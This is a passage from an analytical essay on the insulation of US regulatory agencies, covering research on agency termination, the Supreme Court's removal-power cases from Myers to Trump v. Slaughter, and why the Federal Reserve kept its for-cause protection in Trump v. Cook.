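The evidence that changes of power endanger agencies is stronger. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) traced 426 agencies that the federal government set up between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them, or 59%, no longer existed by the end of 1997. Many scholars had thought that agencies were almost never abolished. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only 27 of 421 had ended, but his sample left out agencies that were both created and abolished between 1923 and 1973.

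Lewis then estimated that an agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created, and about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Agencies created under one party's unified control that later faced unified control by the other party were about 25% less likely to survive 30 years. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those the executive had set up on its own.

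An agency's work often continues after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining functions to a new board within the Department of Transportation. For this reason Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied programs instead of organizations. They found that Congress often restructures or ends programs and changes their funding, and they linked this to partisan differences between the current Congress and the one that enacted the program. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the sample covered 2,059 programs established between 1971 and 2003, and program deaths spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration.

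Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested the common belief that agencies become steadily safer as they age. They argued that politicians learn about an agency mainly from its rare public failures, and wait for more information before they pay the cost of replacing it. In data on 395 agencies, of which 227 ended, the risk of termination rose at first, peaked at around five years and then declined. Agencies were safer when the budget deficit was large. Politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money, but closing an agency costs money at first, for example in severance pay and concessions to its supporters. The risk was over 60% higher under unified government than under divided government, as one would expect if the difficulty of reaching agreement protects agencies.

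Lewis returned to the data in 2004 to test whether insulated agencies last longer. The estimates imply that requiring party balance roughly triples an agency's typical lifetime, and that exemption from the White House's normal budget review quadruples it. Fixed terms lengthen it by about half, though this estimate is imprecise. The commission form by itself halves the typical lifetime, perhaps because commissions have a reputation for being slow and make easier targets. A commission with both fixed terms and party balance still lasts about two and a half times as long as an otherwise similar agency with none of these features.

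Lewis argues that insulated agencies last longer mainly because Congress has less reason to abolish them. Fixed terms and party balance do little to stop Congress from abolishing an agency, but they limit the president's influence, which should keep the agency's policies closer to what Congress wants. Lewis assumed this closeness because no good measure of it existed. If the assumption is right, some agencies survive because those with the power to abolish them have little reason to, and a change in what Congress wants could put these agencies at risk.

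An agency can also lose its independence and still survive. Lewis cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast that found presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments. The board would count as surviving throughout, as would the Federal Trade Commission today, although the president can now dismiss its members at will.

### Other reasons to insulate

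Political insurance competes with an explanation closer to the commitment problem. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the House, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the current one but fail to agree on it, because each fears that the others will change it later. Insulating the agency makes agreement possible by limiting what each can do afterwards. Politicians would then have a reason to insulate agencies even if they were all sure of keeping their seats.

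Some governments have insulated institutions when they had little to fear from elections. Britain's Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, within days of winning a majority of 179 seats. In Egypt, President Sadat's government established a considerably independent constitutional court in 1979, although no election threatened it. Tamir Moustafa, in *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007), attributed this to the need to convince investors that the state would respect their property. Insurance against losing office doesn't explain either case well, but both governments had an obvious need to convince people that they would keep their commitments.

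Ran Hirschl's *Towards Juristocracy* (2004) gives a less flattering account of why politicians give power to judges. Hirschl studied Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa, and argued that established elites who felt they were losing control of elected politics moved decisions to courts that shared their outlook. Economic elites and senior judges supported the change for their own reasons. This resembles insurance, since the elites were preparing for defeat, but the courts Hirschl describes protect one group's preferences instead of whoever is out of office. That probably makes them less durable, because they will tend to lose supporters as the elite declines, while a court that protects all losers gains new defenders at each election.

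Insulation may also help voters. *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that moderate insulation can bring policy closer to what the majority wants. Even if politicians match the typical voter on average, each one leans to one side, so policy can swing when a new president takes office. An agency that only partly follows each new president can reduce these swings. If this argument is right, undoing insulation may harm the public even when the party that does it has just won an election.

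### The dismissals since 2025

Political insurance only partly explains the dismissals at American agencies since 2025. The presidency changed party in 2017, 2021 and 2025, so neither party could reasonably expect to hold it 90% of the time. In the worked example, a patient party keeps the insulation when its odds of holding power are close to even. If the Republicans had been making this calculation, they should have wanted to preserve limits that would also bind the next Democratic president.

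One possible answer is that a president's interests differ from his party's. A president in a final term gains little personally from protection that helps his party after he leaves. In the example, someone who cares only about the current period gains 3 by undoing the insulation, whatever the odds at the next election. The administration also held that the protections were unconstitutional, and people who believe this may want to remove them even if doing so later hurts their own side.

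The theory is also a poor guide to how the insulation ended. Moe expected it to last because laws are difficult to repeal, but the administration did not need a repeal. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium, quotes a letter of 12 February 2025 in which the acting solicitor general told senators that the Justice Department would no longer defend the for-cause protection of certain commissioners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Removal Power*, the administration argued that the 1935 precedent behind such protections either did not cover modern agencies or had to be overruled. Once the president acted on this view, the agencies' defenders would have needed a new law to stop him, so the difficulty of passing laws worked against them.

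A court ruling can also reach every agency with a similar clause, so a president who wins one case may free himself from many statutes at once. The more agencies Congress insulates in the same way, the more a president gains by winning such a case. The Supreme Court accepted the administration's argument in June 2026, so a future Congress that distrusts a president can't restore for-cause protection at an agency like the Federal Trade Commission by ordinary legislation. It would have to rely on other devices from Moe's list, such as detailed statutes and a larger role for the courts.

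## Removing agency heads in the United States, from Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

For 91 years, Congress could protect the members of a regulatory commission from dismissal over policy. The Supreme Court ended this on 29 June 2026, when it overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) by 6 votes to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Both cases concerned the Federal Trade Commission. A president can now dismiss a commissioner without cause by letter, whereas before the ruling he would probably have lost the resulting lawsuit.

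This dispute exists because the Constitution contains so little about removal. Congress can impeach officials, and the president appoints senior officers with the Senate's consent, but no clause states who else may dismiss them. The First Congress faced the question in 1789, when it created the first departments. Some members thought the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, as it did to an appointment. Others thought Congress could decide who held the power, while James Madison's group held that the Constitution had already given it to the president. Congress adopted a clause about who would keep a department's papers "whenever the said principal officer shall be removed from office by the President." The wording assumed that the president could dismiss the officer, without stating where the power came from. Lawyers still disagree about how much this "Decision of 1789" settled.

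### A postmaster and a commissioner

President Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without seeking the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Myers sued for his lost pay, and in *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Court rejected the claim by 6 to 3. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, himself a former president, reasoned that because no president can execute the laws alone, he must be able to choose the people who act for him and to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible." Taft's language was sweeping, but the law at issue was unusual in giving the Senate a veto over dismissals. For-cause protection limits the president's reasons for dismissing an official and gives the Senate no part in the decision.

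Nine years later the Court heard a case about that second kind of law. William Humphrey, a conservative Republican, was two years into a seven-year term at the FTC when Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign. He refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for his lost salary.

The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. Justice George Sutherland wrote that the FTC's duties were "neither political nor executive, but predominantly quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative." The commission advised courts on remedies, investigated for Congress, and filled in the details of a general law against unfair competition. On this view, the commissioners used none of the president's executive power, so Congress could decide when he could remove them. Sutherland also made the practical argument that someone who holds office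 at another person's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence against the latter's will." A replaceable safety panel is unconvincing for the same reason.

Within weeks, the House made use of the decision by adding removal protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions. Dozens of other agencies eventually had similar protection. In 1958 the Court applied *Humphrey's* again, to a commission that settled claims from people imprisoned or interned in the Second World War.

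Roosevelt lost little, because Humphrey had died and his estate could recover only back pay. The decision mainly affected later presidents, who could expect to lose the same lawsuit. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), observed that no president since at least the 1950s had tried to remove a member of a classic independent commission without a legitimate reason. For most of that time, the likely consequences of such a removal were serious enough to deter presidents from trying.

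### How the exception shrank

In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court voted 7 to 1 to uphold a law that let the attorney general dismiss an independent counsel only for good cause. The counsel was a prosecutor who investigated senior members of the executive branch. Chief Justice William Rehnquist set aside the "quasi" labels and asked instead whether the protection stopped the president from performing his constitutional duties. He concluded that it did not. He also conceded in a footnote that the FTC's powers, even those of 1935, would now count as executive "at least to some degree," which gave up the original reason for the protection even as he extended it. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that the Court had swept *Humphrey's* "into the dustbin of repudiated constitutional principles."

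The next three cases favored the president's power to remove officials. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that supervises auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the justices assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause as well. A president unhappy with the board would have had to persuade commissioners he could not freely replace. The Court struck down this double protection by 5 to 4. The SEC's own statute contains no removal clause, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in 2026, but its commissioners had been secure for decades because nearly everyone assumed they were protected.

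In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), again by 5 to 4, the Court struck down the removal protection of the bureau's single director. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president can generally dismiss executive officers at will, with two exceptions. The first, from *Humphrey's*, covered expert commissions with several members, and the second covered *inferior officers*, who are supervised by a presidential appointee. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended the ruling to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, by 7 to 2. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court declined in both cases to decide whether to overrule *Humphrey's*.

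| Case | Office | Limit on dismissal | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Myers* (1926) | Postmaster | Senate consent | 6–3 | Struck down |
| *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) | FTC commissioner | Stated causes | 9–0 | Upheld |
| *Morrison* (1988) | Independent counsel | Good cause | 7–1 | Upheld |
| *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) | Member of auditing board | Two layers of cause | 5–4 | Struck down |
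| *Seila Law* (2020) | Head of consumer finance bureau | Stated causes | 5–4 | Struck down |
| *Collins* (2021) | Head of housing finance agency | Cause | 7–2 | Struck down |
| *Slaughter* (2026) | FTC commissioner | Stated causes | 6–3 | Struck down |

In 2021, the results of these cases gave Congress reason to think that commissions were safe, but the Court's reasoning was less reassuring. In *Seila Law*, Roberts had even suggested that Congress could fix the consumer bureau's defect by turning it into a multi-member agency. Yet the Court kept describing the president's power in broader terms and had stopped defending the logic of *Humphrey's*.

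### The dismissals of 2025

Early in his second term, President Trump began dismissing commissioners who had for-cause removal protections, although *Humphrey's Executor* was still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports dozens of these dismissals, and lawsuits by members of at least eight agencies. Gwynne Wilcox of the NLRB and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, brought the first of these suits to reach the Supreme Court.

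District judges reinstated Wilcox and Harris in early March 2025. A panel of three appeals judges then allowed Trump to remove them again, and in April the full appeals court put them back. According to Roll Call's *Appeals court reinstates board members Trump fired* (2025), the full court's judges cited the Supreme Court's instruction that lower courts must follow its precedents until it changes them. On 22 May, the Supreme Court let the president remove Wilcox and Harris while their cases continued. Its unsigned order said the government would probably show that both boards "exercise considerable executive power," and that the government would suffer more from a dismissed officer staying on than the officer would from losing the post.

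Kagan disagreed on both points. She objected that the order never mentioned *Humphrey's*, although that case decided the matter, and that it weighed the wrong harms. She thought the Court should have weighed the president's interest against that of Congress and the public in having the boards work as the law intended. The majority, she wrote, "all but declares *Humphrey's* itself the emergency." She saw no urgent need to lift the limits on removal before the Court had heard full argument, because fourteen presidents had lived with them since 1935.

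Rebecca Slaughter's case followed the same course. President Trump dismissed her from the FTC in March 2025 because, according to the dismissal letter, her continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Her fellow Democrat Alvaro Bedoya also sued but later resigned, leaving only her claim. When an appeals court let her return in September, a White House spokesman said he hoped lower courts would soon "cease their defiance of Supreme Court orders," according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Commissioner Can Stay in Office for Now, Court Says*. The Supreme Court removed her again on 22 September without giving reasons (Dwyer, 2025, *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*). At the December hearing, Roberts called *Humphrey's* a "dried husk," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

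Delay normally protects a delegate, but under these interim orders it benefited the president. He controlled the FTC for most of the fifteen months between the dismissal and the final judgment. Even if the justices had ruled for Slaughter, he would still have had over a year of decisions from a commission without Democrats. For-cause protection is much weaker if the official is kept out of office while the courts decide whether it applies.

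### The argument from accountability

Roberts's majority opinion in *Slaughter* starts from the opening words of Article II, which vest "the executive power" in one president. The framers considered an executive council and rejected it. Alexander Hamilton had warned that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility," because each can blame the others. Roberts concluded that everyone who uses executive power does so on the president's behalf and must answer to him, and that the president answers to the voters, who should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" if an agency governs badly.

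The Supreme Court easily showed that the FTC uses power of this kind. The agency enforces about 80 statutes, issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. In 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Citizens who think this judgment unjust can't vote against a commissioner, and under the old law the president they elected couldn't replace one over policy.

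Roberts also argued that an agency independent of the president is still subject to politics. It needs money and legislation from Congress, so it may become more attentive to Congress instead. He supported this by quoting a 2001 law review article by Kagan, one of the dissenters. The point is a good one, since few agencies are free of all influence, and protecting an agency from one principal often increases the influence of another.

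Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied in dissent that the old arrangement already gave voters a good deal of influence. The president chose the FTC's chair, filled vacancies, could use the budget process to influence policy, and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. The agency's priorities had shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. The NLRB research that Lewis cites supports her argument. It found that presidents took about two years to gain control through appointments, so by this measure for-cause protection delayed accountability by perhaps half a presidential term.

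Whether that delay is a defect depends on what Congress wanted from the agency. Roberts treats a commissioner who resists an elected president as a failure of democracy. But anyone who creates a commission to solve a commitment problem wants its commissioners to resist to some degree. Sotomayor similarly listed stability and impartial administration as values that compete with responsiveness. Elected politicians also chose this tradeoff themselves when Congress passed the protections and presidents signed them.

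But Roberts identified a weakness in her position. If Congress may protect the FTC because independence is useful there, it is hard to see why it could not also protect the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency, or most of the Justice Department. Slaughter's lawyers proposed a reasonableness test, which Roberts called "neither limiting nor much of a principle." Slaughter had also accepted that presidents must be free to dismiss purely executive officers and that *Seila Law* was correct, so she had little room to draw the line elsewhere. Sotomayor answered that Congress had done nothing so extreme in nearly a century under *Humphrey's*, and that courts could step in under the *Morrison* test if it ever did. This is convincing as a prediction but less satisfying as a rule, because a court would still have to decide how much interference is too much.

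### The argument from history and practice

Both sides cited the First Congress in support. Madison told the House in 1789 that "the Legislature has no right to diminish or modify" the president's executive power, which he said included removal. Roberts treats this as decisive. If the Constitution gives the president the removal power, Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit the pardon power.

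Sotomayor replied that the House had been debating a different question, whether the president needed the Senate's consent to dismiss someone, and had decided that he did not. No version of the bill would have barred Congress from listing the permissible causes for removal. She cited the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, whose work broadly supports presidential removal power but found that Congress had not ruled out such limits in 1789. She seems to be right on this narrow point, which matters because *Myers* drew heavily on the same debate.

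The early agencies are more ambiguous. In 1790 Congress set up a five-member commission to manage the national debt, and its members included the vice president and the chief justice. The president could not dismiss either from his main job, so Sotomayor counts the commission as partly independent. Roberts answers that the president could dismiss the other three members, who were cabinet secretaries, and could probably have removed the vice president and chief justice from the commission too. No president seems to have tried to remove either of them.

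The dissent's strongest argument rests on later practice. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission for-cause protection in 1887, and for almost 140 years presidents of both parties signed similar laws. Roberts pointed out that a long-standing practice can still be unconstitutional. In 1983 the Court had struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law, even though Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions over fifty years. Sotomayor answered that the legislative veto broke explicit constitutional rules about how a bill becomes law, whereas no clause mentions a presidential power to dismiss officials. When the text is silent, such long agreement between the two elected branches ought to carry some weight, and the majority gives it almost none.

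Sotomayor had more trouble defending the precedent itself. *Humphrey's* upheld the FTC's protection because the commission supposedly used no executive power, and by 2026 nobody, including Slaughter, would defend that description. Roberts complained that the dissent kept only the parts of the case it liked. Sotomayor could reply that *Morrison* had already given a better reason for the same result, and that Congress had relied on that result to build dozens of agencies. That leaves her defending *Humphrey's* mainly for its consequences. Roberts's theory is tidier, but it has an exception for the Federal Reserve, whose protection the Court kept on historical grounds in a companion case the same day.

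### The protection went and the powers stayed

Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but was worried about what would follow. Congress had let the commissions enforce laws, write rules that work much like laws, and decide disputes that might otherwise go to court. For example, the SEC can regulate to keep markets fair, and the FTC can define and prohibit "unfair or deceptive" practices. Gorsuch argued that after *Humphrey's*, giving such powers to commissions became more attractive because the president could not easily control the commissions.

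The Court's decision removed that obstacle and left the powers in place. "The ability to judge disputes in-house remains, but now the house is white," Gorsuch wrote. He thought the powers could have a greater effect in combination than separately. A business that has offended the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but coordinated action by several would be much harder to withstand.

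Nobody can be sure that Congress would have acted differently had it known. Gorsuch admits that Congress also gave broad powers to ordinary agencies whose heads the president could always dismiss. But the evidence that it would have acted differently is fairly strong for the FTC. Sotomayor quotes a 1941 history of the commissions by the political scientist Robert Cushman, who found that nobody had proposed an FTC that wasn't independent. Congress would presumably have granted some of these powers anyway, but probably narrower ones.

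Congress will find it difficult to take the powers back. It granted them with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. A president who now controls the powers has a strong reason to veto a bill that removes them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. If everyone votes, an override needs 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators can block it. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect." It resembles Elster's example of entrenched property rights, except that here the higher threshold protects powers that Congress never meant the president to control.

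The ruling removed almost every obstacle to the president taking over a commission's decisions, while Congress, which had delegated those decisions, now needs a supermajority to recover them. Models of delegation in monetary policy mostly have one principal, who may regret a promise. With two principals, one can take over decisions that the other delegated, and the one that delegated them may then be unable to cancel the delegation.

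Sotomayor suggested that if the FTC had acquired too much executive power over the years, the Court could instead strike down the excess and keep the commissioners' protection from removal. Roberts had done something similar in 2021, when he fixed a defect in the appointment of patent judges by changing their powers. Sotomayor's remedy would have returned the problem to Congress in an easier form, because a president who wanted the FTC to have those powers would have had to bargain for them. The Court would also have had to decide which of the agency's powers went too far, and Roberts thought all the main ones were executive.

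Gorsuch wants the courts to narrow agencies' powers. He would enforce the *nondelegation doctrine*, which forbids Congress to hand its lawmaking power to others, and require clear authority from Congress before an agency claims an extraordinary power. If the Court followed him, presidents would control much less. But independent regulation would not return, because Congress would have to write the rules itself and ordinary courts would decide more of the cases.

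The Court did not formally rule on whether the FTC's powers can survive without the removal clause. Roberts noted in a footnote that the Court had previously struck the invalid clause and kept the rest of the statute, as seven justices agreed to do in *Seila Law*. The FTC's powers will therefore probably survive, though companies have a strong incentive to argue otherwise. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld orders that stopped the NLRB from investigating SpaceX and two other employers, because the board's unconstitutional structure probably tainted its investigations. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the appeals court let the trial judges decide whether they could strike the removal protection and keep the rest of the statute. If they can, the board's investigations could proceed under members whom the president may dismiss.

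The law still allows no more than three FTC commissioners from one party, but nothing requires the president to fill the other seats. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that only Republicans remained at the FTC, and that Trump had also dismissed Democrats from the agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and product safety. Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more between administrations. A company deciding whether to rely on an FTC rule now has to consider who will win the next presidential election.

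### Who else the president may dismiss

Roberts reserved judgment on several kinds of official, including judges of some specialised courts that Congress has created outside Article III of the Constitution, which governs the ordinary federal judiciary. Judges of these courts, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, serve fixed terms and have some protection from removal. The government itself said that these courts raised different questions. Sotomayor could not see why, because the Court has treated decisions by executive bodies as a use of executive power. Agencies that mostly hear cases, such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, may argue that they raise different questions too.

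It is also uncertain whether Congress can still protect inferior officers from removal. In 1886 the Court let Congress protect some officers appointed by department heads, and *Morrison* did the same for the independent counsel. *Slaughter* did not overrule either decision. Yet Roberts relied on Madison's image of a "chain of dependence" from the president down to "the lowest officers," which a single protected official would break. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling may also affect administrative law judges, who hear cases inside agencies, and the job security of civil servants.

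Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the civil service, though other precedents still protect it. At the hearing, the government accepted that the logic of its case extended to inferior officers and perhaps to career staff. Gorsuch noted that the administration had already issued a rule earlier in 2026 that moved tens of thousands more positions, at both independent and ordinary agencies, into a category without the usual protection against dismissal.

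### What Congress can still do

Congress still designs the agencies, and the Congressional Research Service lists several ways it could respond. Congress could take back some of the agencies' powers, divide them among other agencies, or abolish a commission. It could also require Senate confirmation for more officials, add procedures an agency must follow before it acts, or set how many members must be present or agree.

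A quorum rule gives the Senate some leverage, because an agency that needs three members to act cannot do so if the Senate refuses to confirm a third. A supermajority rule gives the minority party leverage. If a five-member commission needs four votes to act and has three members from the president's party, at least one member of the other party has to consent.

Both rules need careful drafting now that the president can dismiss any member. If the law requires the votes of four fifths of the members in office, the president could dismiss both members of the other party, and the remaining three could pass anything they all supported. A fixed requirement of four votes prevents this, although a president might still replace an opponent with a more agreeable member of the opponent's party, if the Senate confirms one.

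These rules can only stop an agency from acting. They would help against a president who wanted to use the FTC to punish a company, but a president who wanted the FTC to leave a company alone could dismiss two commissioners and deprive it of a quorum. For-cause protection guarded against both kinds of pressure, because a majority secure from dismissal could open a case the White House disliked or refuse one it wanted.

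Most of these changes also need a new law, which the president could veto, just as he could veto an attempt to take powers back. A majority of senators can refuse to confirm nominees without a new law, which probably makes this the most practical option when the president's opponents control the Senate. Refusing also leaves the agency short of members, and because quorum rules vary widely, the effect would differ between commissions.

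Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and an earlier case he cited treats gathering information as part of that work. The members of a body that investigates and publishes its findings might therefore keep their protection from removal, as long as the body cannot issue binding rules, impose penalties or take anyone to court. Outside the exceptions the Court has kept or left open, Congress can no longer give a commission both independence and power over private parties.

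## Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection, and how far it reaches

When the Supreme Court let President Trump remove Gwynne Wilcox and Cathy Harris in May 2025, it rejected a warning that the same reasoning would let him dismiss the people who set interest rates. In its unsigned order, quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025), the Court called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Justice Kagan disagreed, writing that the Federal Reserve's independence has the same foundations as that of the boards Wilcox and Harris had served on. She called the majority's order a "puzzle."

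The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the American central bank, and its structure is unusual. Commercial banks own its twelve regional banks, and a public Board of Governors oversees them. The president appoints the Board's seven members, and the Senate confirms them, for staggered 14-year terms. The governors decide monetary policy together with representatives of the regional banks, and the Board also regulates much of the banking industry. The Fed sets its own budget. Under the Federal Reserve Act, the president can remove a governor only "for cause," which the Act does not define.

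### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111-year history, so no court had needed to decide what "for cause" meant for a governor. President Biden appointed Lisa Cook to the Board in 2022, and later to a full term ending in 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. The president has been able to dismiss the agency's director at will since *Collins v. Yellen*, so Pulte's own job depended on Trump. Less than half an hour after the letter appeared, Trump posted that Cook must resign. On 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal.

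Justice Clarence Thomas sets out the allegation against Cook in his dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In June 2021, before she joined the Board, Cook took out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan and agreed to make it her principal residence for a year. Two weeks later she took out a $540,000 mortgage on a property in Georgia and made the same commitment. Lenders often charge less for a mortgage on a main home than on a second one. In his letter, Trump called her conduct "deceitful and potentially criminal" and, at a minimum, grossly negligent. Cook denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged her. She says the president wanted her out because she would not set interest rates to suit him.

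Cook sued three days after the letter. On 9 September a district judge issued an injunction that kept her in office, holding that "cause" covers only what a governor does in office and that Cook had a constitutional right to a hearing before she lost the job. An appeals court declined by 2 to 1 to suspend the injunction, with the majority relying only on the missing hearing. The dissenting judge thought that the constitutional guarantee of due process did not apply, because a public office is not the holder's property, and that fraud was an excellent reason for removal.

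The government then went to the Supreme Court, which had sided with the president in the other removal cases while they were still being litigated. Here the Court put off its decision, heard argument in January 2026 and ruled on 29 June. Cook kept her seat for those ten months, which preserved her independence, whereas the wait in Rebecca Slaughter's case at the FTC had favored the president. Justice Samuel Alito complained that the Court should have issued a brief order the previous autumn, and that its delay had stalled the case in the lower courts.

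### What the Court decided

Roberts wrote for a majority of five, with Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices. The Court was deciding only whether to suspend the injunction, which depended on whether the government was likely to win in the end. The government had already conceded that the Fed's protection was constitutional and that a policy disagreement was not cause. It argued that the president should win anyway, because courts could not review his reasons, or because his reasons were good enough, or because no court could keep Cook in office while the case continued. Roberts thought accepting any of these arguments would turn for-cause protection into at-will removal.

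On judicial review, he noted that the government accepted a role for the courts if a president gave no cause at all. But a court can't tell whether a president has given a cause without deciding what "cause" means. He also cited a line of common-law decisions, going back to an English case of 1615, in which judges examined the reasons for removing officials.

The government argued that cause included any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook wanted to limit it to the causes found in other removal statutes, which are inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, and ineligibility for the post. Roberts rejected both definitions and required a "substantial threshold," but did not fix exactly where it lies. Courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether it shows that the person is unfit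 for the office or the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. Taking bribes from a bank she supervised would plainly be cause to remove a governor, while an unpaid parking ticket would not. Private misconduct from before the appointment falls somewhere in between. Cook wanted to exclude it altogether, but the majority did not.

Roberts justified a high threshold by the effect a low one would have on governors still in office. If any misstep could serve as a pretext for dismissal, they would have that in mind when deciding "what to say and how to vote." Gehring made the same point about agents who foresee a sanction.

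The ruling on interim relief may matter as much as the definition of cause. Thomas would have let a wrongly dismissed governor seek back pay at most, and he pointed out that the Court had never upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer. Roberts replied that the old courts of equity could not decide who held an office, but could protect the person in it while another court decided. Otherwise a president could remove a governor for no good reason and keep her out for as long as the lawsuit lasted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the decision confirms that courts can also protect other officers in this way. But those officers must first show that their removal was probably unlawful, and after *Slaughter* few agency heads can.

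Cook won on procedure. In cases from 1901 and 1903, the Court had said that "notice and hearing are essential" before the removal of an officer with a fixed term. Roberts concluded that Congress had this rule in mind when it created the Fed in 1913. A governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding before the president makes a final decision. She has no right to a trial or a meeting with the president, and an exchange of letters is enough. The government suggested that Trump's social media post, which told Cook to resign and linked to a news article, had given her notice. Roberts rejected that argument.

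Thomas had a fair objection based on the statutes' text. In July 1935 Congress provided that the president could remove members of the National Labor Relations Board only "upon notice and hearing," and only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. A month later it restored the Fed's removal clause, which it had accidentally deleted in 1933, without including any of those words. On paper, Wilcox at the NLRB had stronger protection than Cook at the Fed. Wilcox still lost her post and Cook kept hers, mainly because the Court viewed their institutions differently.

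The Court did not settle whether Trump may lawfully remove Cook, as Kavanaugh stressed in a separate opinion. The Court had no evidence from either side, and the mortgage documents were not in the record.

### Whether the history supports the exception

The government had not challenged the Fed's protection, but Thomas did, and Roberts answered him by upholding it. Roberts begins his history during the Revolutionary War, when the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Congress realized, he writes, that it would have to "tie its own hands," so it gave the job of maintaining a sound currency to the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Congress chartered the similar First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816. The president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander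 Hamilton had described the commitment problem almost two centuries before Kydland and Prescott when he argued for private control, saying that mere suspicion of political interference would damage a public bank's credit.

The same history gives less reason to expect such arrangements to last. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, and Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of the Second Bank's in 1832. Private appointment kept most of the directors outside the president's control, but it could not stop either bank's charter from expiring. Congress regretted the first decision within five years. After the second, the country went without a central bank for almost 80 years, despite repeated financial panics.

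Thomas denied that the Fed belongs to this tradition. He argued that the two early banks held no governmental power, since they did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as their lender of last resort. Hamilton defended the First Bank by saying its rules resembled those of a private partnership. The people behind the 1913 Act despised American banking and took the German Reichsbank as their model. President Wilson insisted on adding a government board to supervise the system, and Cook sits on that board.

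The Board's powers illustrate the difficulty. It can write rules for commercial banks, limit fees for debit-card payments, fine a bank up to $1 million a day for breaching its reporting requirements, and ban individuals from working in banking. Under *Slaughter*, carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties is executive power, which the president must be able to control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined neither the majority nor Thomas, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. She asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it, whether all the Board's regulatory powers are really connected to monetary policy, and whether other agencies might find exceptions of their own.

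Roberts replied that the early banks did have a regulatory role, since they acted as a check on the state banks. He also argued that the tradition can change. In his view, its essential principle is that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy, and a modern economy needs a more powerful central bank to uphold it.

This shows that the founders wanted a national bank at some distance from the president, but it doesn't fully justify Roberts's conclusion about the Board of Governors. The early banks restrained other banks through their own business, while the Board can fine them. Most of the early directors were independent because private shareholders chose them. The president chooses every governor, and Congress then protects them from removal, as it did at the FTC. The early banks are a much better precedent for the Fed's privately owned regional banks than for the public board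 that supervises them.

The arrangement's age doesn't distinguish the Fed from the FTC either. Congress created them a year apart, in 1913 and 1914, and the majority in *Slaughter* gave little weight to more than a century of laws protecting commissioners. So Kagan's objection still seems right. There is a convincing reason to treat the Fed differently, which is the damage that political control of money can do. But that reason is mostly practical, and the Court did not accept practical arguments for the FTC's independence.

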